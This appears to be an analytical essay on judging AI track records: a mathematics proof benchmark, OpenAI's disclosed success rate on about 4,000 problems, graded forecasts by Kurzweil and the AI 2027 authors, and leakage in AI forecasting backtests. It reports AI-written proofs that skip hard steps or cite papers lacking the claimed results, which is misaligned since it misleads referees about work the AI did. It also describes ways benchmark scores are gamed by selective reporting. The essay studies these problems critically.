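Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A system with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 50 percent. If there is no penalty for wrong proofs, a system might as well submit everything it writes, and the referees have to find the errors.

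First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. The organizers gave each one attempt at ten new problems between October 2 and 5.

| System | Built by | Models used | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and four others | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
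| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 of 10 |

Siege solved three of the ten problems, fewer than MerLean, but it submitted only five solutions. Someone who has to check every proof by hand may care more that 60 percent of its submissions were correct than that it solved three out of ten. In Tao's example, the leader hid failures by withdrawing the team. Siege also withheld answers, but First Proof published how many, so readers could tell that 60 percent was not its success rate on the whole test.

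Three of the systems used GPT-6 Astra, and they solved nine, seven and four problems. A company advertising the model could truthfully say that a system built on it had solved nine out of ten. That system also used four other models and cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone (First Proof, 2026).

Even a complete record of ten problems leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the ten were a random sample from a large set of similar problems, seven correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 percent. Each system also ran only once, so the results don't show how much its score would vary between runs.

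First Proof said in its press release that the best systems had improved since the second batch. They may well have, but the scores are poor evidence of it because the problems were different, the limit on the length of the known proofs had risen from eight pages to twelve, and systems now had a reason to leave problems unanswered. To measure progress, the organizers would have to give old and new systems the same problems under the same rules.

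### 372 out of about 4,000

Outside First Proof, AI developers announced solutions to problems that no human had solved. In August, *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, criticized such reports for not disclosing all the problems the developers had tried, which made it impossible to calculate the success rate or the average cost. It cited OpenAI's August 1 announcement of new results on ten problems as one example.

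When a developer doesn't publish how many problems it tried, other people guess. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on Mastodon, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get those ten results, a success rate of 2 percent. Readers had no way to check the rumor. If OpenAI had tried only twenty problems, withholding the number would have made a very good result look poor.

OpenAI disclosed much more in October. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported were organized into 372 groups, one for each problem. OpenAI also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on

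372 / 4,000 ≈ 9 percent.

A mathematician can use the figure of 4,000 to estimate that a similar problem has perhaps one chance in eleven of yielding something worth publishing. Without that figure, a reader might have assumed that the model could solve most open problems.

Of the 372 problems with "progress", OpenAI classed 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 234 problems were therefore classed as fully solved, or 6 percent of those tried.

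Counting the failed attempts also raises the apparent cost of each success. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much as the successful ones, the total comes to about 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress. That is still very cheap for research mathematics, but a university would need to use the 32-hour figure in its budget.

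Leech and colleagues contrasted the 9 percent with a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later list may have contained harder problems, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse. A success rate is useful only to someone who knows what kind of problems it covers. The 9 percent is also consistent with GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten at First Proof, because those ten problems all had known proofs of at most twelve pages, whereas some of OpenAI's 4,000 may have no short proof.

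One remedy is to test models on randomly chosen problems, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does with conjectures from recent papers. A developer then can't improve its result by picking problems that suit its model, and the success rate on the sample is an estimate of the rate for the whole collection it was drawn from.

### When the failures matter to a proof

Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step. The 3,600 or so failures don't weaken these proofs, which are valid however many attempts the model needed and whether or not it ever proves another theorem.

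Readers still have to make sure the computer checked the right theorem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that Lean can accept a proof of a statement that differs from the one the mathematician intended. Comparing the two statements is usually far less work than checking the proof. For example, one of OpenAI's results set a new limit on where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, can equal zero. The paper is 199 pages long, but the theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function.

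The failures matter much more when people or AI models do the checking, because they sometimes accept a wrong proof. Suppose a developer's model produces 300 correct proofs, and its reviewers accept all of those and 2 percent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong then depends on how many attempts it took:

| Attempts | Correct proofs | Wrong proofs | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
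|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 4,000 | 300 | 3,700 | 74 | 20% |

The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but they accept many more wrong proofs in the second case because they see many more. Readers who want to know how far to trust an unchecked proof therefore need the denominator even for an existence claim.

AI-written proofs may be especially likely to get past a hurried reviewer. Referees in First Proof's second batch repeatedly found that the systems explained the routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the claimed result. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics, and so few corrections among hundreds of papers don't suggest careless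 checking. But that count was early, and errors in long proofs can take months to find.

OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. This limits what outsiders can learn about how much human help the model usually needs, though it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid. OpenAI also said that the zeta function result didn't come from its standard procedure, so the average of three hours is a poor guide to how long that proof took.

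### What outside testing costs

First Proof can confirm the number of attempts because it runs the systems itself, but this means it can't test the models behind the most impressive claims. For its second and third batches, it admitted only systems built on public models, because the organizers wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use and to publish all the logs. GPT-6 Astra finished its test on October 5. The next day, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts from a model that would not have been eligible.

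The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is an unpaid panel that formed after OpenAI sought outside advice. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice about how to release its results, but said it was important to keep evaluating its internal models while working to release them. A company could also let outsiders run a fixed set of problems on an unreleased model and publish the score, although readers wouldn't see some of the logs.

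The work is also hard to scale up. Each batch uses up ten unpublished results, which contributors have to keep off the internet until the test is over. Contributors to the second batch had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. They could discuss their problems with an AI system only if its provider kept no data. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on those terms, so the preliminary tests excluded it. Thirty specialists then had to spend two days grading in person.

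The organizers asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they were considering for testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI donated. For the third batch, they also had support from Google.org, the US defense research agency DARPA and two private funds. For the second batch, they spent the companies' donations on creating problems and grading solutions, including modest research grants for the referees, and paid none of it to the editors or directors. One of the editors, Nikhil Srivastava, is also a member of AGMAI, whose members accept no payment for that work.

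A donor would find it hard to buy a better score, because the referees don't know whose solution they are reading and anyone can compare their reports with the published proofs. Anthropic donated and still scored three out of ten. A donor could more easily influence decisions the organizers make before grading, such as which systems to admit and how to score unanswered problems. There is no sign that this has happened, but First Proof plans another batch for January 2027, and a company that dislikes its results can stop donating.

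## Public predictions about AI by Ray Kurzweil and the authors of AI 2027

First Proof's referees had to decide whether each proof was correct, but people who grade predictions about technology often have to decide first what the predictions meant. A forecaster who used vague words can then argue for whichever meaning came true.

### What "likely" means

In March 1951 a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to approve the report, what odds he had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 percent. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the phrase, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

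The board had agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility" but not on a probability, so nobody can score its forecast. No attack came, so a forecast of 20 percent would have earned a Brier score of 0.04, and one of 80 percent a much worse 0.64.

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

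Some expressions of probability are clearer than others. In a CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 80 percent of analysts put "unlikely" within ten points of 20 percent. Their most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60 percent, but only 49 percent came within ten points of that. In a larger survey that Andrew and Michael Mauboussin ran decades later, most people's readings of "a real possibility" still ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their article.

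Kent wanted to give a few words fixed meanings, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues thought this gave language a false precision, and he never got the whole office to adopt the scheme. He suspected that writers liked phrases such as "serious possibility" partly because nobody could hold them responsible afterward.

Forecasters can also explain away a clear prediction after it fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and asked those who had been wrong what had happened. Many said they had almost been right, that only their timing was off, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Such excuses are sometimes true,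 but the experts whose forecasts had come true rarely said they had almost been wrong.

### Kurzweil grades himself

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and early speech recognition systems. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of its predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven of his 108 predictions, and gave his own tally, which IEEE Spectrum published in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). That October, Kurzweil graded the book again in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010).

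| Kurzweil's verdict | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong, or about ten years off | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

Kurzweil was right to object to the critic's list of seven predictions, because a critic who lists only the misses is also disclosing selectively. But the book hadn't changed between January and October, so the 39 extra predictions in his October count must have come from dividing or selecting its text differently. The share he counted as correct or essentially correct fell from 94 to 86 percent.

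Even if the verdict on each prediction stays the same, Kurzweil's score depends on how much credit the middle categories get. Of his 147 predictions, 78 percent were rated entirely correct. Adding the "essentially correct" ones gives his headline figure of 86 percent. Giving half credit for the "partially correct" ones would raise it to 92 percent, and giving full credit would raise it to 98 percent.

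Kurzweil mostly used "essentially correct" to mean that a prediction would come true within a year or two of its deadline. He defended this standard by citing his prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges that it is human. He argued that if this happens in 2033 instead, his vision will still have been right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

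Kurzweil's defense is reasonable for his general view that computing improves exponentially, but poor for his specific dates. He gave the dates special importance, writing that he began forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that a business that had relied on his dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in trouble.

### The same predictions, graded by strangers

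Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organized the best-known independent gradings. He first graded ten randomly chosen items from the 2009 predictions himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then split the chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on two forums, Less Wrong and Reddit's futurology group. Eighteen people signed up, and nine did the grading.

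*Assessing Kurzweil*, his account of the method, explains how he tried to keep the grading fair. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so someone who stopped early wouldn't have graded only the easy or famous ones. The volunteers made 531 assessments; one graded all 172 statements, and another only ten. They allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011, but gave him no benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. A prediction counted only if someone in 1999 could have understood it and profited from it.

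A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded nearly all the same statements. Armstrong's post on the results, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, gives both groups' verdicts. He recruited more people to grade the 2019 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 46 people volunteered and 34 sent in their grades.

| Graders | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Couldn't decide |
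|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | about 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | about 13% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

The 12-point gap between the first two groups probably reflects who the graders were and what they had been told, since it can't come from grading different predictions. The Youtopia volunteers weren't told to judge each statement separately from its neighbors, and most of the statements they graded had only one grader. The 42 percent score is therefore much less exact than it looks, but even the most generous independent grading was far below 86 percent.

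Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did clearly worse, with 52 percent of the verdicts a plain "false". The 34 graders differed by about one step on a five-step scale for a typical statement. They were unanimous on only five statements, mostly about virtual reality, and called all five false. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". One reader who commented on the graders' instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, couldn't work out what a prediction about employees' learning meant.

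Some of Kurzweil's predictions counted as wrong because they came true only after the deadline. He had predicted that most meetings and lessons would be online in 2019, and the pandemic moved them online just before the volunteers did their grading in spring 2020. Armstrong had told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019.

The lowest grade comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who found in *Futurist predictions* that 7 percent of Kurzweil's predictions were accurate. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that covered more than one book, because an admirer had cited the list in support of the 86 percent figure. The two figures are therefore based on different sets of predictions and different standards.

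### Two predictions, four scores

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing" and that mice, microphones, displays and printers would communicate by short-range wireless. He graded it correct because wireless devices were spreading and he hadn't said that cables would be gone. Armstrong called it weakly true. Almost every display still had a cable, so a strict grader would call the claim about devices false.

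Another of Kurzweil's predictions begins "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", meaning dictation software. The rest of the prediction is that people still use keyboards and that the software is far more accurate than human transcribers. Kurzweil conceded that most text wasn't dictated, but he pointed to new phone apps and graded the prediction partially correct. Armstrong called it false.

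| Way of scoring | Cables | Dictation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's verdicts, with half credit for "partially correct" | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Armstrong's verdicts, with half credit for "weakly true" | 0.5 | 0 | 25% |
| Every part must be true | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Each claim counts separately | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 40% |

Counting each claim separately rewards padding, though it seems the fairest method. The only true claim in the dictation prediction is that people still use keyboards. Armstrong's list similarly split one prediction into two statements, that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and that local roads were still mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but noted that the second seemed trivial. Because of the split, a prediction that would otherwise have counted as a complete miss scored one out of two.

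Armstrong's rules gave full credit for easy predictions, since hindsight makes many things look obvious. This leaves it unclear whether 42 percent is a good score. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. IEEE Spectrum replied that the French were already using almost three million terminals for such tasks in 1987. As a better test for next time, one reader of Armstrong's results suggested having ordinary people mark which predictions they agree with when the forecaster makes them. Ten years later, anyone could see whether the forecaster had done better than they had.

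### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company that automates its own programming and research and builds a superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Much of his reputation comes from a scenario he wrote in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent. Readers also heard of the 2021 scenario because it had been fairly accurate, and they don't know how many other scenarios failed.

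*AI 2027* is much easier to grade than Kurzweil's book because it contains dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published on February 12, 2026, compares 15 of these numbers with what happened and gives the full list in a spreadsheet.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
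| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expressed the result as a pace, where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The leading company was worth $300 billion in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that it would reach $500 billion in about two months, but it took about six, so by a simple count of months its pace was about a third. They put the overall pace at roughly 0.65. Counting from April 2025, the scenario's rapid takeoff runs from month 21 to month 33. Dividing by 0.65 moves it to months 32 to 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

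The 0.65 depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown nearly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They instead grouped the predictions by subject to stop computing power from dominating the result. Their reason was sensible, and the choice made their scenario look less accurate, but announcing the method in 2025 would have been better.

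AI 2027 published a graph that didn't match the forecasting model it was meant to show, so progress can be compared with either one. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. Progress on this measure ran at 0.66 of the pace in the graph and 1.04 of the pace in the forecasting model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. The first measures the accuracy of the forecast that readers saw, while the second is more useful for judging whether the forecasting model works.

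They also graded the scenario as behind on how much AI speeds up AI research. After publishing it, they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, partly because a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Their estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as their original starting point. In a comment on the blog, the AI Futures Project (2026) said the grade was arguably too harsh because there had been real progress during the year. Whether the forecast failed depends on whether it was about the level of the speedup or the increase, and the authors should have specified which.

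The verdicts on the story's descriptive passages are softer, such as "seems correct" and "fairly accurate". Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that one prediction was easy because it was already true when they published it. They also conceded that the leading company was ahead by less than the scenario's three to nine months, and gave a new estimate of zero to two months. A reader objected that nobody could check the new estimate because they hadn't named the company.

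Outsiders have graded AI 2027 informally. One reader of the blog would have given the scenario 75 to 80 percent, and another posted ChatGPT's estimate of 70 percent as of March 2026. Neither set grading rules in advance. All these grades except ChatGPT's cover only 2025. The scenario's predictions for 2026 will soon provide a harder test. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in yearly revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion that year.

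### Scoring one path among several

The AI 2027 authors have said that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for the arrival of such AI, but that their median dates were later. These statements are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, and all later years together 50 percent. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an even chance that the AI will arrive after 2029.

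A forecaster who gives the AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027 loses little credibility to a skeptic who gives it 2 percent if it doesn't arrive that year. The skeptic thought that outcome was 98 percent likely and the forecaster thought it was 80 percent likely, a ratio of only about 1.2. If the AI does arrive in 2027, the forecaster gains much more, having thought this ten times as likely as the skeptic did. Both results are fair if the forecaster published all the percentages. A forecaster who published only the story could take credit for a hit and dismiss a miss as one path among several.

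Readers also can't grade the story as a whole. Ten independent details with an 80 percent chance each would all come true only 11 percent of the time, as with the skilled tipster's ten tips. Readers can still grade each dated number and the probabilities that the authors publish beside the story.

Measuring pace also has a weakness, because a scenario that is only ever judged "slow" can never be judged wrong. Kurzweil's label "essentially correct" has the same problem. Lifland and Kokotajlo partly avoid it by using the pace to predict new dates, which can also turn out to be wrong.

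The AI Futures Project has been open about revising its forecasts. Its blog announced a new forecasting model on December 31, 2025, and on January 27 explained how its dates had changed since *AI 2027*. By February, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Luu describes a less visible kind of revision, which someone who reads only the latest prediction won't notice. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would grow by more than a year every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so his predicted date had moved 18 years later in the space of 15 years.

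### Panels that publish every forecast

A panel avoids some of these problems because everyone answers the organizers' questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 people about long-term dangers to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

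Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. Across this question and three on test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and experts about 25 percent. Four related questions can't establish that the experts are better at forecasting AI, since one surprise could have decided them all. But if the institute had published only the overall result, readers would not have seen the difference.

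Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a public survey from the start of 2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, its respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the best model reached 81 percent. The respondents also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue. *AI 2027* was also too high on SWE-bench Verified and slightly too low on revenue, so at least the direction of its errors was common at the time.

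The institute now runs LEAP, a three-year panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) prints the full questions and the results for each one, which has already helped outsiders find a mistake. One question asked what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute first presented the answers as probabilities. But someone could be certain that a quarter of the panel will say "rapid" and still think it very unlikely that most will. After a blogger explained the error, the institute corrected both the report and its summary, *Introducing LEAP*.

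Summaries can still be selective. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a LEAP blog post had left out important qualifications about when AI will match superforecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report.

Much of what LEAP asks about is still years away, so readers will not be able to judge much about its accuracy for some time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 LEAP repeated a question from its first survey for the first time. Readers can therefore see how the panel's forecasts have changed without relying on anyone's memory.

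### What a reader can ask for

These cases suggest five requirements for a prediction record:

1. Each prediction has a date by which it must come true.
2. It contains a number or a yes-or-no test.
3. It names a person or source that will settle the answer.
4. The forecaster publishes the full list of predictions, including the misses.
5. There is a baseline, such as a simple trend or other people's forecasts of the same thing.

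Kurzweil's prediction about cables would have met the first three, and would clearly have been wrong, if it had read: "More than half of the computer displays sold in the United States in 2009 will connect without a cable, according to the research firm IDC."

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done this in few words. In January 2018 he published a table of predictions about technology, nearly all worded as "by" or "no earlier than" a date, and he has scored them publicly every year since. He labeled the most distant ones "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049.

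The annual State of AI Report (2026) meets the fourth requirement. It lists all 69 forecasts that it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives both the hit rate of 48 percent and the rate with half credit for partial hits, 57 percent. The grades are self-assigned, but readers can regrade every forecast.

Without a baseline, though, 48 percent could be excellent or poor. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent in Luu's assessment, largely because he makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make rash ones.

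### Forecasts that are hard to state precisely

Kent's colleagues had a serious objection to insisting on numbers. The most important questions, such as whether AI will transform society, aren't numerical, and a forecaster who insists on a number may end up predicting something less important. A model can do well on SWE-bench Verified without being much use to a company. Lifland and Kokotajlo also note that some of the benchmarks they now consider most important didn't exist when they wrote *AI 2027*.

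One answer is to forecast several imperfect measures together. If test scores, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete all rise as predicted, it is harder to argue that nothing important has changed. Another is to have people judge the outcome, as LEAP plans to do by asking its panel how fast progress has been. The judges will disagree, as Armstrong's did, but the forecaster isn't one of them and readers can see how much their judgments differ.

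Kent advised forecasters who couldn't give odds for an event to call it "possible", with no adjective, so that readers would prepare for it without mistaking the word for an estimate. Such a warning can be valuable, but the forecaster shouldn't later count it as a successful prediction.

Kurzweil has shown that a vague idea can become a precise forecast when an opponent has money at stake. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the winnings going to charity. People had argued for decades about what passing would involve, so the two men negotiated detailed rules. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor wins if a computer first passes in 2033.

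## Records of AI forecasting systems

A person who forecasts world events needs years to build a record, but the developer of an AI forecasting system can produce one in an afternoon with a backtest. The developer picks a past date, such as January 1, 2025, gives the system only information from before then, and asks it to forecast events that have happened since. The outcomes are already known, so the developer can score the forecasts immediately.

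An AI system's record on questions that had already been resolved when it was tested is weak evidence of its forecasting skill. The system may have learned the outcomes, the people who wrote the questions may have known them, and the developer may have tried dozens of versions and reported only the best.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

A language model learns from text up to a cutoff date, and testers usually ask it only about later events. But its training text may include material from after the stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. It may have guessed,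 since newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit. Testers can avoid this doubt by asking only about events after the model's release.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and search engines don't reliably exclude information from after a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even correctly dated results can hint at later events, because today's search engine may favor pages that became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

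A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no. One benchmark of questions settled by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have been settled that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of that benchmark's questions and at least 10 percent of another's.

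Testers who write questions afterward from news reports have a different problem, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset of such questions included one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90 percent of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way. Simple programs could exploit such patterns to answer more than 80 percent of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

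Testing many versions of a system and reporting the best makes it look more accurate than it is, even if no answers leak. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good prompts on the same past questions, and their Brier scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best will on average score about 0.019 better than a typical one (1.87 × 0.01). The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* once put the superforecasters' lead over the best AI at 0.017, which it equated with about a year of progress. The developer could therefore appear to have made about a year's progress by reporting only the best prompt.

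Paleka and colleagues didn't prove that these flaws had inflated any published claim. But a developer can't easily rule them out, and the live tests that accompany backtests are often too small to do so. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers also tested it on 64 open questions, but acknowledged that these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

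### Live tests with other people's questions

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a public test that only asks about events that haven't happened yet. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute publishes 500 questions every two weeks and gives entrants 24 hours to answer. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The rest come from templates that ask how a data series, such as a share price, will change. The institute publishes every entrant's forecasts after a day and ranks the entrant after 50 days, so nobody can change or withdraw a bad forecast once the outcome is known.

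Entrants to ForecastBench also can't improve their scores much by skipping hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, reports that a system must answer at least 95 percent of the questions to appear in the ranking. ForecastBench fills in any missing answer as 50 percent. That earns a poor score on most questions, but a system loses nothing by skipping one that is truly an even bet.

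A developer that enters several systems has a better chance of a lucky score. In July 2026, three entries from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which covers only the data questions and appears after about ten days. Early leads there may not last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one did in April, after more questions had been settled. Readers can download all the entries, but they can't always tell how many came from the same developer because some are anonymous.

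An honest forecaster can lose a live test to rivals that exaggerate their confidence. Suppose every question resolves yes if one candidate wins an election and no if the other does, and the race is even. An honest forecaster says 50 percent every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Two rivals each give a different candidate a 100 percent chance, so one scores a perfect 0 and the other scores 1. Their average of 0.5 is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's score, yet one of them is certain to finish first. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing systems over several separate periods, so that no single event decides all the results.

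### Have the machines caught up?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the top system, built by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about 41 percent of the time. The result is compatible with equal skill but doesn't prove it, since a small test can miss a real difference.

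The comparison also relies on old human forecasts. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. The newest AI systems answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay the same. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute had made a similar point and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

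ForecastBench shows entrants the market's price from ten days before the deadline, so a system can get a respectable score on market questions by copying it. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price, and scores them on an index where always answering 50 percent earns 50 points. Dominus calculated that the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9.

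Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Each would have been significantly better than the price if tested alone, without the correction, and Dominus argues that such a test is fair for them because other people had singled them out earlier. Even so, there is little evidence that any AI system adds much to the market price.

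The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered up to 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It picked the ten best bots using only the other questions and then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on the 99, so luck that helped a bot get picked did not count toward the bots' result.

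In the spring, the bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above, too wide to show which team was better. Halving its width would take about four times as many questions, or nearly 400. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the previous such comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind.

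Metaculus ranks bots by their total score instead of their average, which gives developers a reason to have their bots answer more questions. A bot called futuresearch had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions. A bot gains points on a question if it does better than the other bots and loses points if it does worse. Developers can therefore still benefit from having a bot skip questions on which they expect it to do worse than average.

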